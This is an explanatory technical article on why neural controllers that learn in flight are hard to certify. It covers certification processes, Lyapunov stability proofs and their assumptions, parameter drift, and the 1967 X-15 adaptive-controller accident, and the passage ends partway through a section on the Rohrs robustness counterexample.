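# Verifying and certifying neural controllers that learn in flight, and what this suggests for AI models that keep learning

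## What is an adaptive neural controller, and why is it hard to certify?

An adaptive neural controller is a program that changes the weights of a small neural network while controlling an aircraft or other machine. Adaptive control dates from at least the 1960s, and neural networks entered flight control research in the 1990s. The aim is to keep an aircraft flyable in conditions its designers did not foresee, such as a jammed aileron, a missing piece of wing, or airflow that differs from the wind-tunnel data. Boeing builds adaptive control into a guided bomb, the Joint Direct Attack Munition. But *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found no commercial aircraft that used a controller of this type.

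Adaptive neural controllers are hard to certify mainly because civil regulators want evidence, before the aircraft enters service, that the software does what its specification requires. Learning in flight changes the controller, so it is no longer quite the one the engineers tested.

### Feedback, gains and margins

Suppose a pilot pulls back on the stick and the flight computer interprets this as a command to raise the nose at 5 degrees per second. A gyroscope measures the actual pitch rate as 3 degrees per second. The computer subtracts the measured rate from the commanded rate, gets an error of 2 degrees per second, and moves the elevator (the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down) to shrink that error. It repeats this many times a second. This is called feedback control, and the physical system being controlled, here the aircraft with its actuators, is called the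 plant.

How far should the elevator move? In the most widely used design, which Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, describe, the command is a sum of three terms:

elevator command = K₁ × error + K₂ × (error accumulated over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of error)

The constants K are gains, which set how strongly the controller responds to a signal. If they are too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly, and if they are too high, the controller repeatedly overcorrects and the nose swings up and down.

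The swinging happens because the computer, the elevator and the airframe all take time to respond. This delay hardly matters when the nose moves slowly, but when it moves quickly the lag can reach half a cycle. A push meant to stop the nose rising then arrives while the nose is falling and drives it further down. If the loop also returns the disturbance at full strength, the oscillation never dies out.

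A stability margin measures how far a loop is from that condition, and engineers quote it in two parts. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's strength could grow before the oscillation sustains itself. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop could tolerate. A loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees, measured at one cycle per second, can take another eighth of a second of delay before it goes unstable.

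Margins exist because no design model matches the real aircraft. *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, a slide lecture by Rushby of the research institute SRI International, lists rivets, dents, paint, dirt and weight distribution among the differences that margins have to cover. Unmodelled dynamics are behaviour that the model leaves out altogether, such as actuator delay or fuselage bending. They do most harm when a controller acts fast and hard, because quick commands can make the structure vibrate.

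### Fixed, scheduled and adaptive controllers

Gains that suit one flight condition can be wrong for another. Aerodynamic force grows with the square of airspeed, so at twice the speed one degree of elevator deflection has roughly four times the effect. A loop with a gain margin of 3 at the lower speed would be unstable at the higher one.

With a fixed controller, designers compromise by choosing one set of gains that is tolerable at every flight condition. A gain-scheduled controller has a table of gain sets, and the computer looks up the one for the current speed, altitude and configuration. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, points out that this makes testing convenient, because at any one flight condition the scheduled controller is an ordinary fixed controller. Engineers can verify each set of gains, by simulation and flight test,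 at the condition they chose it for. This is still a lot of work. Rushby counts as many as 30 gain schedules on one aircraft, each needing certification, and the controller also has to blend smoothly from one to the next.

An adaptive controller changes its own parameters during operation, using measured errors to refine them according to how the aircraft is responding. Wilkinson and colleagues use this to distinguish it from a scheduled controller, which also changes its gains but only selects values that engineers worked out beforehand.

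| | Fixed | Gain-scheduled | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the gains | Engineers choose one set | Engineers fill a table, and the computer looks up an entry | The computer adjusts them from measured error |
| Gain sets to verify | One | Up to about 30, plus the blending | No finite list |
| Unforeseen damage | Copes only within its margins | Copes only within its margins | May cope, if it adapts quickly and stays stable |

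A controller can adapt indirectly or directly. Indirect adaptation first estimates a model of the aircraft, such as how much pitching acceleration a degree of elevator now produces, and then calculates the control law from that estimate. Direct adaptation adjusts the control law without this estimate, using the tracking error, which is the gap between the aircraft's response and the desired response. The desired response comes from a reference model, a mathematical description of, for example, a pitch rate that rises smoothly to 5 degrees per second and levels off. Control that adjusts parameters to close this gap is called model reference adaptive control, or MRAC.

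Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, put the difference in symbols. Write the plant as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where x is the state of the aircraft (pitch rate, angle of attack and so on), ẋ is its rate of change, u is the control command, and f and g are functions that nobody knows exactly. In an indirect scheme the network estimates f and g. In a direct scheme it produces g⁻¹(ẋ_d − f), the command that would give the desired rate of change ẋ_d. The two turn out to be close relatives, with similar mathematics and similar rules for updating the network.

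The choice matters for safety, though. If an estimate of an aerodynamic quantity leaves its physically plausible range, the computer can go back to a value from a table, provided the jump does not itself upset the aircraft. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that direct adaptation may have no such bounds and no baseline to go back to. The case for safety may then rest entirely on analysis done before the first flight.

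### What the neural network does

The network in most of these controllers is small. Jacklin illustrates the idea with a single neuron that has six inputs, and remarks that it is mathematically the same thing as multiplying a row of numbers by a column. In such a controller the network's output is

u_ad = w₁β₁ + w₂β₂ + … + wₙβₙ

The β terms are inputs that the designers chose in advance, such as pitch rate, the pilot's command, a constant, or perhaps the product of two measurements. The w terms are the weights, which change in flight. At each step the computer adds a small correction to every weight, based on the current error and scaled by an adaptation rate. Jacklin and colleagues put the typical number of parameters in the dozens.

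The network's output is often added to the command from a conventional controller, as on a NASA F-15 in the 2000s. If the elevator loses half its effect, the conventional controller still commands its usual deflection, so the nose rises too slowly and a tracking error persists. Without needing a diagnosis of the fault, the network increases its weight on the pilot's command until the elevator moves about twice as far as before, and the error fades.

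Rushby notes that in this arrangement two components share one task and can interfere with each other. Fast adaptation makes this worse. It shortens the time the pilot spends in a badly behaved aircraft, but Emami and colleagues note that aggressive learning can drive actuators to their limits and excite unmodelled dynamics.

### Why anyone wants one

The usual argument for adaptive control is that no schedule can list every condition an aircraft might face. Jacklin observes that the possible degrees of control-surface failure, airframe damage and upset (an aircraft thrown into an extreme attitude) form an infinite set. Adaptation could also help where the aerodynamics are merely uncertain, because designers of a fixed controller have to be conservative across everything they are unsure of, which reduces performance.

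Rushby doubts much of this. Advocates of adaptive control often cite the DC-10 that crashed at Sioux City, whose crew had lost all hydraulics and steered with engine thrust, and the Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh after its rudder swung hard over. Rushby replies that it would be better to improve the aeroplane in both cases. For recovery from upsets, he would prefer a higher-level program that is programmed with aerobatic manoeuvres to one that alters the primary controls. His reply is fair for failures that designers can foresee and engineer out, but less convincing for damage that nobody listed. He does see merit in a more modest use of adaptation, to trim the aircraft more efficiently and reduce the number of gain schedules while a conventional controller enforces the limits.

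### How civil aviation approves software

Verification is checking that the software does what its designers specified. Validation is checking that the specification, and the product built to it, meet the real need. Certification is the regulator's formal finding that the evidence satisfies the airworthiness rules. Software can pass verification and still fail validation, and Jacklin names incomplete or badly defined requirements as the most common reason for this.

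The certification process starts with the whole aircraft and works down to the code. Industry documents set out each stage, and regulators accept following them as a way to show compliance.

- Safety engineers work out what happens if a function fails, and class each failure by its severity.
- The severity determines a design assurance level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The level sets how rigorous the development and checking must be.
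- Engineers write system requirements, break them down into high-level and then low-level software requirements, and write code to meet those. They trace every link in both directions. Tracing downward shows that no requirement went missing, and tracing upward exposes code that no requirement called for.
- Testers derive test cases from the requirements, with the expected result of each. They also measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests exercised.

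DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA issued in 2011 to replace DO-178B, covers the software stages. Formally, it is one acceptable route among others. Jacklin says that in practice nobody had defined the alternatives to DO-178B, so developers treated its guidance as requirements.

*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) spells out the assumption underlying all of this, that engineers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before the system operates.

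### Where learning breaks the process

Adaptive neural controllers are hard to certify because they change in service, not because they use neural networks. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a fuel gauge that uses a neural network to convert sensor readings into a fuel level. Its developers trained the network on data from a detailed model of the fuel system, checked it against separate data, showed mathematically that its output could not change abruptly between the test points, and then froze it. After that, the concerns were much the same as for a conventional gauge.

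Even then, most of the process survives. Jacklin sorted the DO-178B guidance into 25 topics and judged only six of them harder for adaptive software:

- performance requirements
- software requirements
- the verification plan
- test cases and procedures
- the overall certification plan
- life-cycle data

Coding standards, configuration management and problem reports are no harder than usual for an adaptive controller. Wilkinson and colleagues went through the individual objectives of DO-178C with one example controller in mind and found difficulty in more places than Jacklin had. For instance, they doubted that tracing could demonstrate the complete behaviour of a system that keeps changing, whereas Jacklin had seen no special problem with tracing.

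The first difficulty is stating the requirements. Nobody can test "keep the aircraft flyable after damage" until someone specifies how much damage. Rushby thinks it is almost impossible to state a useful assumption about this. If part of a flight surface is missing, for example, the assumption would have to say whether it came off cleanly or is still attached and flapping.

Testing fails for a different reason. Each weight is a real number, so even a narrow permitted range contains infinitely many sets of weights, and no review or test campaign can show that the software meets its requirements under all of them. Testing only a sample of values would still take too long. Trying ten values for each weight in a network with twelve weights gives a trillion combinations. At one simulation per second, these would take more than 30,000 years to run, and they would cover only a single speed and altitude.

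A fixed controller also has infinitely many possible inputs. Testers divide them into classes within which the software behaves alike, and test a few members of each. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted to do the same for learned weights, but reported that no such technique was known. It is also hard to specify the expected result of a test, because a tester can load any weights into the computer on the bench but cannot tell which weights the aircraft will have after an hour of turbulence.

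Running all of a conventional controller's code in tests is decent evidence that its behaviour has been thoroughly tested, because the code determines that behaviour. Code coverage is much weaker evidence for an adaptive controller, since much of its behaviour depends on its weights. A short test can run every line of the update rule and still visit only a tiny fraction of the states that the rule can reach.

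Jacklin argues that stability margins also have no meaning for a system that is never constant, because they describe a linear loop with constant gains. Engineers can still calculate them in simulation for one frozen moment at a time. Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues identify comparable tools for nonlinear systems as a key missing step towards certification. The regulations themselves are less of a barrier, because the US rules for transport aircraft do not mention gain or phase margins. They require, for example, that certain oscillations die away quickly, which a flight test can show. But without meaningful margins, engineers lack their usual reason to believe that the aircraft will behave equally well on flights nobody tested.

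Redundancy, the standard protection in critical systems, is also less effective for adaptive controllers. Two teams can write the same function independently and compare the outputs to reveal a fault in either version. But Jacklin notes that two different adaptive controllers may reach the same result in different ways, so their outputs can disagree before then even when neither is faulty.

As Jacklin and colleagues acknowledge, adaptive software behaves the same way every time it gets the same inputs from the same starting point, so the common description of it as non-deterministic is misleading. Rushby objects that an adaptive controller is not "a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm", and the important word in that objection is "fixed". The controller's response depends on everything that has happened to it since its weights were last set, and the engineers did not choose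 that history.

Some developers go further and hold that ordinary methods can satisfy every item in DO-178B. Jacklin accepts that they could write all the documents, but he replies that the standard gives no measure of whether a verification plan is good enough. The regulator and its delegates decide that, and they had little basis for deciding because there was no approved adaptive controller to compare against.

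### Assuring versions or assuring the rule

Aviation already has a process for changing software. The developer proposes a change, analyses its impact on the original safety assessment, and repeats any affected verification before putting the new version into service. This process assures each version separately. Gain scheduling fits it too, because all the versions are verified in advance. But a controller that updates its weights fifty times a second goes through 180,000 versions in an hour, too many for anyone to examine individually.

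The update rule, however, is fixed code of modest size, which engineers can specify, trace and analyse like any other code. The alternative is therefore to assure the rule by showing that, from any permitted starting point and on any flight within stated conditions, it never leads to an unsafe controller. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend roughly this. They would confine each learned parameter to a range that engineers have verified, detect any departure from that range and provide a fallback, and rely more on mathematical analysis than on testing. They thought this possible within the existing framework, but cautioned that some of the necessary tools did not yet exist. In *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby (2009) would move away from checklists of objectives towards a safety case, an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that the particular system is safe.

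Confining the weights to a verified range is not enough to guarantee stability. Control theorists have long known that some systems are stable at every fixed setting of their parameters but unstable when the parameters move among those settings. An argument about the learning rule therefore has to cover how the weights move as well as the values they may take.

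## What do the stability proofs guarantee?

Engineers usually assure a learning rule by proving that the aircraft stays stable while the rule changes the controller. For an idealised aircraft, the standard proof guarantees that the tracking error shrinks to zero. With a realistic neural network, it guarantees only that the error ends up within some bound. Neither version guarantees that the controller learns the correct parameters, or that the aircraft flies well during learning.

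Most of these proofs rely on a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that is never negative and grows with the system's errors. A marble released in a bowl cannot roll higher than its starting point, because friction only removes energy. Similarly, if V never increases, the errors can never exceed a limit that depends on their starting values. Engineers can therefore bound the errors without solving the equations of motion for every possible flight.

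### The proof on one example

Take a plant with a single state x, which might be the pitch rate:

x′ = x + u

The prime means rate of change, and u is the control command. Without control, any deviation grows by a factor of 2.7 every second. The reference model is

xₘ′ = −2xₘ + 2r

where r is the pilot's command. If the pilot holds r constant, xₘ settles smoothly at r. The controller is

u = −kx + 2r

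so the plant under control obeys x′ = (1 − k)x + 2r. The ideal gain is 3, because the plant then has the same equation as the reference model. But the designers do not know the plant's coefficient, so they cannot simply set k to 3. They let the controller start from some other value and adjust it by the adaptation law

k′ = g·e·x

where e = x − xₘ is the tracking error and g is the adaptation rate. If x is positive and higher than it should be, k rises and the feedback pushes x down harder. Teachers often use plants like this one, and Safe AI Lab's *Introduction to Adaptive Control* (2020) works with x′ = x + 3u.

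The proof starts by finding how the error changes. Subtracting the reference model from the plant gives

e′ = −2e − (k − 3)x

The next step is to choose a Lyapunov function that counts both the tracking error and the error in the gain:

V = e²/2 + (k − 3)²/(2g)

Its rate of change is e·e′ + (k − 3)k′/g. Substituting the error equation and the adaptation law gives

V′ = −2e² − (k − 3)·e·x + (k − 3)·e·x = −2e²

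Designers choose the adaptation law so that the two terms containing the unknown gain error cancel. The law does not contain the ideal gain, 3, so the computer can run it even though that value is unknown.

Since V′ is never positive, V never increases, so e and k stay bounded. The error also goes to zero. V cannot fall below zero, so its total decrease over all time, which is the accumulated value of 2e², is finite. If the error kept returning to some fixed size, that total would be infinite unless the error came in ever briefer spikes. Such spikes would require e to change faster and faster, which is impossible because everything on the right-hand side of the error equation is bounded.

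The same argument does not apply to k, because V′ contains no term that shrinks the gain error. Once e is zero, V stops falling and k stops changing, even if the gain error is not zero.

For an aircraft with several states, e² becomes a weighted sum of squares and products of the errors, and k becomes a table of gains. *Memory-Based Data-Driven MRAC Architecture Ensuring Parameter Convergence* (2016) sets out these classical laws, which also guarantee that the tracking error goes to zero.

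### What the controller learns depends on its history

Suppose the pilot commands nothing, so r = 0 and xₘ = 0, and a disturbance has left the plant at x = 1 with k = 0. The error is then simply x, and the equations become x′ = (1 − k)x and k′ = g·x². Dividing one by the other and integrating gives a curve that x and k must follow:

g·x² + (k − 1)² = 1 + g

At first x grows, because the gain is still below 1 and too weak to hold the plant. It peaks as k passes 1 and then dies away. Setting x to zero in the equation shows where the gain ends up:

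k = 1 + √(1 + g)

The gain settles at 2.41 for g = 1 and at 4 for g = 8. It reaches the ideal value of 3 only if g = 3.

The proof holds in every case, but the resulting controllers differ. If engineers froze the gain at this point and the pilot commanded 1, x would settle at 2/(k − 1), which is 1.41 with slow learning and 0.67 with fast learning. With learning left on, the error would reappear and the adaptation law would correct it. So the guarantee covers a controller that keeps learning, but not a frozen copy of it.

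The gain depends on past disturbances as much as on the adaptation rate. Suppose g = 1 and a gust knocks x back to 1 each time the plant has settled. The gain goes from 2.41 to 2.73, then 3, then 3.24. After n upsets it is 1 + √(1 + n), or about 11 after a hundred. The gain never decreases, because its rate of change, g·x², cannot be negative. The proof covers each recovery but not the gusts, because the plant equation has no term for them.

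### Persistent excitation

The parameters do converge to their correct values if the signals in the loop vary enough, a condition called persistent excitation. In the example, holding the command at r = 1 is sufficient. As x settles at 1, the error can stay at zero only if (k − 3) × 1 is zero, so k must converge to 3.

If the controller also learns the gain l on the pilot's command r, so that u = −kx + lr, a constant command is no longer enough to identify the correct gains. With x and r both at 1, the error stays at zero whenever l = k − 1, so k = 5 and l = 4 works as well as the correct pair, k = 3 and l = 2. Distinguishing the two pairs requires a changing command.

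Emami and colleagues give the formal condition for a network whose inputs form a list μ:

∫ μμᵀ dτ ≥ αI, over every window of length T

Here α is a fixed positive number and I is the identity matrix. With one parameter, the condition requires the accumulated value of μ² to reach at least α in every window, however late in the flight. The run with r = 0 fails the test because x decays. With several parameters, the inputs must exercise every combination of weights in every window, so that no combination can change without affecting the error. For a linear plant, the command needs roughly one frequency component per unknown parameter, and a sine wave counts as two, so twelve unknown parameters would need about six sine waves at once.

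Under persistent excitation, the tracking error and the parameter errors both shrink exponentially. *Exponentially stable adaptive control. Part I. Time-invariant plants* (2022) starts from this standard result. Designers can choose a command that excites the reference model, but the proof needs excitation in the plant itself. *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* (2015) shows that persistent excitation of the reference model carries over to the plant only in a weak form. The time window over which excitation is guaranteed depends on how large the errors were at the start, so no single rate of convergence holds for all initial errors.

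Persistent excitation is also difficult in practice. The steady flight that passengers want provides very little of it, and the better the controller works, the less error it has to learn from. Emami and colleagues say that engineers deliberately disturb the system at the beginning to help the weights converge, which is more acceptable on a test stand than just after a wing has been damaged. Reusing stored measurements is another way to make up for poor excitation. Research continues, and *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (2026) gives a new proof of exponential convergence.

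### Neural networks: from zero error to bounded error

In the example, one number separates the controller from perfect behaviour. A real aircraft has unknown functions, and a network can only approximate them. Lewis, Jagannathan and Yeşildirek (1999), in *Neural Network Control of Robot Manipulators and Nonlinear Systems*, write the unknown function as

f(x) = Wᵀφ(x) + ε

where φ(x) is the list of fixed functions that feed the weights. The ideal weights W play the role of the number 3. Mathematicians can prove that they exist, but nobody knows their values. The remainder ε is what the network cannot represent even with ideal weights.

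Adding a remainder of this kind to the example changes the result to

V′ = −2e² + e·ε

If ε never exceeds 0.2, V still falls whenever the error is larger than 0.1. When the error is smaller than that, V may rise, so the proof no longer shows that the error goes to zero.

This argument also has a gap. The condition limits e but not k, so the gain can drift indefinitely while the error stays small, and V can grow with it. Emami and colleagues derive the bounded tracking error this way, then note that the weights may still drift. A complete proof must also bound the weights.

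Lewis and colleagues do this for a robot arm in three theorems about a network with one layer of adjustable weights. Below, E is the largest approximation error, D the largest disturbance, and K the smallest gain of the conventional controller working alongside the network.

| Conditions | Tracking error | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| No approximation error and no disturbance | Goes to zero | Bounded, but not necessarily correct |
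| Bounded approximation error and disturbance, with persistent excitation | Ends up at about (E + D)/K or less | Bounded |
| The same without persistent excitation, but with an extra term that pulls the weights towards zero | Ends up within a somewhat larger bound | Bounded |

In the equations, designers can make the error as small as they like by raising the gain K, but high gain also excites dynamics that the equations leave out.

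The guarantee also holds only inside a region, because a network approximates a function well only over a limited range of inputs. The proof depends on the aircraft staying in that range, which it is certain to do only if the error stays small, and that is part of what has to be proved. Lewis and colleagues avoid this circularity by limiting the initial error. The limit is tighter when the desired motion is more vigorous, because vigorous motion uses up more of the range. Calise and Rysdyk, in *Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control using Neural Networks*, prove a similar theorem for the pitch control of the XV-15, an aircraft with rotors that tilt so it can fly as a helicopter or an aeroplane. Their theorem requires slower learning when commands are larger.

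Someone certifying such a controller would want to know how large the region is. Lewis and colleagues say designers don't need to calculate the constants that define it, and recommend simulating the controller, adding neurons and simulating again until performance stops improving. That is sensible engineering, but it means simulation is the only evidence that a particular controller meets the theorem's conditions.

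Stability is harder to prove for networks with two layers of adjustable weights. Their output is Wᵀσ(Vᵀx), where σ is a fixed curve applied to each neuron and V here is the first layer of weights. Changing those weights has a nonlinear effect, so the cancellation in the proof fails. Lewis and colleagues replace the curve with its slope at the current weights and treat the remainder as a further disturbance. The proof then covers ordinary backpropagation, the usual method of training networks, only if the remainder is zero, which they say amounts to assuming that the unknown function is linear. Lewis (1995), in *Neural-Net Robot Controller*, had already argued that backpropagation can produce unbounded weights when it runs inside a control loop. With correction terms in the learning rule and an extra control signal, the error and the weights again stay bounded. Calise and Rysdyk also report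 a stable learning rule for two-layer networks. In a simulated missile manoeuvre, their network coped with the nonlinear aerodynamics much better than a single-layer one.

### What the proofs assume

The guarantees depend on a list of assumptions, most of which are already present in the one-state example.

- **The computer measures the whole state.** The adaptation law uses x itself. If sensors measure only part of the state, the controller needs an estimator for the rest, and the proof has to cover that too.
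- **The structure matches.** Some value of k must make the plant behave exactly like the reference model. This fails if the uncertainty enters where the control has no effect. An elevator can cancel an unwanted pitching moment, for instance, but it cannot replace the lift of a missing piece of wing. Lecture slides by Hovakimyan repeat a complaint from the literature that adaptive controllers have no flag to show that their objective is unsuitable.
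- **The designers know the sign of the control effect.** If the plant were x′ = x − u, raising k would make matters worse, and the law would respond by raising it further. Starting from x = 1 and k = 0 with g = 1, both would become infinite after exactly one second.
- **The plant responds without delay.** Nothing in the example lags behind u. Calise and Rysdyk simulated a controller that was stable with an actuator lag of 0.01 seconds and unstable with 0.03.
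- **The actuator has no limits.** Suppose u cannot exceed 1.2 in either direction. A fixed controller with k = 3 still recovers from x = 1. The adaptive one with g = 1 does not, because x passes 1.2 before the gain has grown enough, and beyond that point even full control cannot bring it back.
- **The plant changes slowly or not at all.** The proof treats the ideal gain as a constant. A sudden failure is acceptable if nothing changes afterwards, because V jumps once and the proof starts again from there. A long dive, in which the airspeed keeps changing, fits less well.
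- **The command is bounded and the update is continuous.** A real computer updates the weights in steps, and Emami and colleagues found that high learning rates caused numerical trouble unless the steps were small.

Proofs for neural networks also require the unknown function to depend on the aircraft's state, which excludes gusts unless the proof treats them as a separate bounded disturbance. For their modified learning rules, Lewis and colleagues also need a known upper limit on the size of the ideal weights.

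Theorists have relaxed several of these assumptions. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, the control theorist Stephen Morse conjectured in 1983 that no adaptive controller could stabilise even a simple system without knowing the sign of the control effect. Roger Nussbaum disproved this the same year. His method in effect tries both directions with increasing force until one works, which would be worrying in an aircraft. Emami and colleagues show a more practical result for designs in which the network corrects an approximate model of the aircraft. It is enough for the model's control effect to have the right sign and be more than half the true value.

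### Transients, margins and handling

Even when every assumption holds, the proof guarantees little about how the error behaves as it converges to zero, beyond an upper limit. V never exceeds its starting value, so the error in the run with g = 1 can never exceed the square root of 10, or 3.16. This limit is loose, since the actual peak is 1.41, and calculating it requires knowing how far the initial gain is from the ideal one.

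*Adaptive Neural Control with Desired Approximation* (2025) uses a bound on the mean-square error to measure transient performance. Because the bound applies to an average, it allows brief, large errors. For example, a mean-square error of 0.01 over 100 seconds is consistent with an error of 1 lasting one second.

The proof also gives no stability margins. These can be worked out for the example by freezing the gain after the run and calculating how much delay the loop could then take before going unstable:

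| Adaptation rate g | Peak of x | Final gain k | Delay the frozen loop tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 | 0.52 s |
| 3 | 1.15 | 3 | 0.44 s |
| 8 | 1.06 | 4 | 0.34 s |
| 99 | 1.01 | 11 | 0.14 s |

Faster learning reduces the peak, and V′ = −2e² holds however large g is, so the proof alone gives a designer no reason to limit the adaptation rate. The drawback of raising it appears in the last column, which the proof does not cover. A later approach, L1 adaptive control, aims to fill both gaps. *Verifiable Adaptive Control Solutions for Flight Control Applications* lists a bounded transient and a guaranteed delay margin as its advantages.

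The theorem is even further from covering handling, meaning how easily and precisely a pilot can fly the aircraft. Calise and Rysdyk build the reference model to satisfy ADS-33, a US military standard for rotorcraft handling, and argue that an aircraft that follows the model closely enough will satisfy the standard too. But when the network has any approximation error, their theorem guarantees only that the tracking error stays bounded, and that bound may be too large to ensure that the aircraft meets the standard. The good pitch response they report comes from simulation.

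The proof also assumes that the pilot's commands don't depend on how the aircraft responds, but real pilots react to what they feel. If the nose responds sluggishly, the pilot pulls harder, just as the controller is raising its gain for the same reason. Together, the two corrections can cause an overshoot, which both pilot and controller then respond to.

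## Why have adaptive controllers failed, and what was changed?

Adaptive controllers have failed mainly by raising their gain until delays and other unmodelled dynamics made the loop unstable. One did this in 1967, on a flight in which the pilot was killed. In the early 1980s, theorists showed that even controllers with stability proofs could fail this way. Engineers have since changed the learning rules to prevent it, but every change either reduces performance or requires knowledge about the aircraft that designers may not have.

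### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 carried aloft and released. In about twelve minutes, it climbed out of the dense air to heights where its tail surfaces had almost no effect, then came back. One of the three X-15s had a controller, the MH-96, that adjusted its own gains.

The MH-96 had no neural network and no stability proof. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it compared the measured pitch rate with the output of a simple reference model and multiplied the difference by a gain. Its designers wanted the highest gain the loop could tolerate, so a circuit called the gain changer raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, and lowered it if the oscillation exceeded a preset size. An oscillation that neither grows nor dies away is called a limit cycle.

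The MH-96 adaptive controller worked without airspeed measurements or accurate aerodynamic data. One X-15 flew 65 times with it, and during re-entry it damped unwanted motion earlier than the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s.

But the gain changer relied only on the oscillation to measure stability, so anything that imitated or hid the oscillation could make it set the wrong gain. Electrical noise and turbulence often pushed the gain too low. Slack in the mechanical linkage could absorb small oscillations and keep the gain too high during re-entry. Large pilot commands were more dangerous because they could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, and the gain changer then raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The control surfaces began to swing as fast as their actuators could move them, and at that speed limit the oscillation sustained itself. The X-15 used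 the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so saturation in pitch could also remove control in roll, as happened briefly on two flights.

On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took this aircraft to 266,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15 |
| 10:31:07 | A motor in a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
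| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle and drives the surfaces back and forth at 26 degrees per second, their maximum rate |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The joint NASA and Air Force board judged that Adams had confused the roll and yaw indications and accidentally turned the aircraft sideways. One instrument displayed different quantities in different modes, which made them easy to confuse. A later NASA review put more weight on the organisation around the pilot. Nobody had tested the experiment's motor for high altitude, and ground controllers kept telling Adams that the flight looked good after they had seen signs of trouble. Barshi and colleagues think the aircraft would very likely have survived if the controllers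 had ended the mission at that point.

The MH-96 removed the last chance of recovery, though it did not start the accident. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to structural loads from the limit cycle, which they think Adams would probably have prevented by switching the system off when he took manual control. NASA's 1971 account differs slightly, attributing the break-up to a loss of damping and control that let the motions left over from the spin continue until they overloaded the structure. In both accounts, the aircraft was out of the spin, and the controller prevented the pilot from flying it out of the dive. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only flight accident to kill the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

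Engineers had known about the limit cycles but considered them benign. The review team studied them with describing functions, a classical approximation for predicting when a nonlinear loop will oscillate. Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, told NASA (2015) that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed this case.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. Their simulation, described in the conference version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), reconstructed the MH-96 from published descriptions and represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off heading, left its planned path near peak altitude and spun into a dive, with limit cycling in the gains.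 They concluded that the MH-96 could not find adequate gains after such a large change in the aircraft.

They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller that had a stability proof. It combined fixed gains designed at ten points along the trajectory with an adaptive term that accounted for the limits of actuator travel. With the same fault, the simulated aircraft completed its flight. On this basis, they say that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with the modern controller.

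That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The simulated fault lasts for the rest of the flight, whereas the real electrical disturbance ended 44 seconds before the limit cycle began. The paper describes actuator limits on how far the control surfaces can move, but the real oscillation ran into a limit on how fast they can move. The new controller also needs the angle of attack and the sideslip angle, and NASA's engineers considered both readings unreliable at high altitude. The simulation does show that a controller designed around a specific actuator failure can handle that failure where the MH-96 could not.

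### How a delay limits the gain

The example plant from the stability proof, x′ = x + u, shows why a high gain is dangerous. Suppose the control signal takes τ seconds to reach the plant. With a frozen gain k and no pilot command, the loop becomes

x′(t) = x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

The stability limit is the delay at which a steady oscillation can sustain itself. Substituting an oscillation of frequency ω into the equation gives two conditions, one for its size and one for its timing:

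ω = √(k² − 1) and cos(ωτ) = 1/k

Together they give the longest delay that the loop can tolerate:

τ = arccos(1/k)/√(k² − 1)

The delays tabulated earlier, such as 0.52 seconds for k = 2.41, come from this formula. It also gives the highest safe gain for a known delay. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the loop is stable only while k stays below about 7.2.

Learning can carry the gain past that limit without any gusts or pilot commands. Suppose the sensor reads 0.1 too high, so that the computer uses y = x + 0.1 in place of x for both control and learning. The reference model's output is zero, so the adaptation law becomes k′ = g·y². At any given gain, the plant settles where

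y = −0.1/(k − 1)

This is small but never zero, so the gain never stops rising. Substituting it into the adaptation law and integrating gives

(k − 1)³ = (k₀ − 1)³ + 0.03·g·t

where k₀ is the starting gain. With g = 1 and a starting gain of 2.41, k reaches 5.8 after an hour and passes 7.2 after about two hours and thirteen minutes.

This slow movement, called parameter drift, is hard to notice because the measured error shrinks from 0.07 to 0.016 over those two hours. The controller appears to be improving until it starts to oscillate. The oscillation then makes y² larger, which raises the gain even faster.

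### The Rohrs counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved stability for several families of adaptive controller. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues tested these controllers on plants with unmodelled dynamics and disturbances in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982). Their fuller analysis, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), became a journal article in 1985.

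All the proofs assumed that designers know the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of lags between the control signal and the output. For the simplest controllers, this means assuming that the output never lags the input by more than a quarter of a cycle at any frequency. Real plants violate this assumption because actuators and structures add lag at high frequencies, where models are also least accurate.

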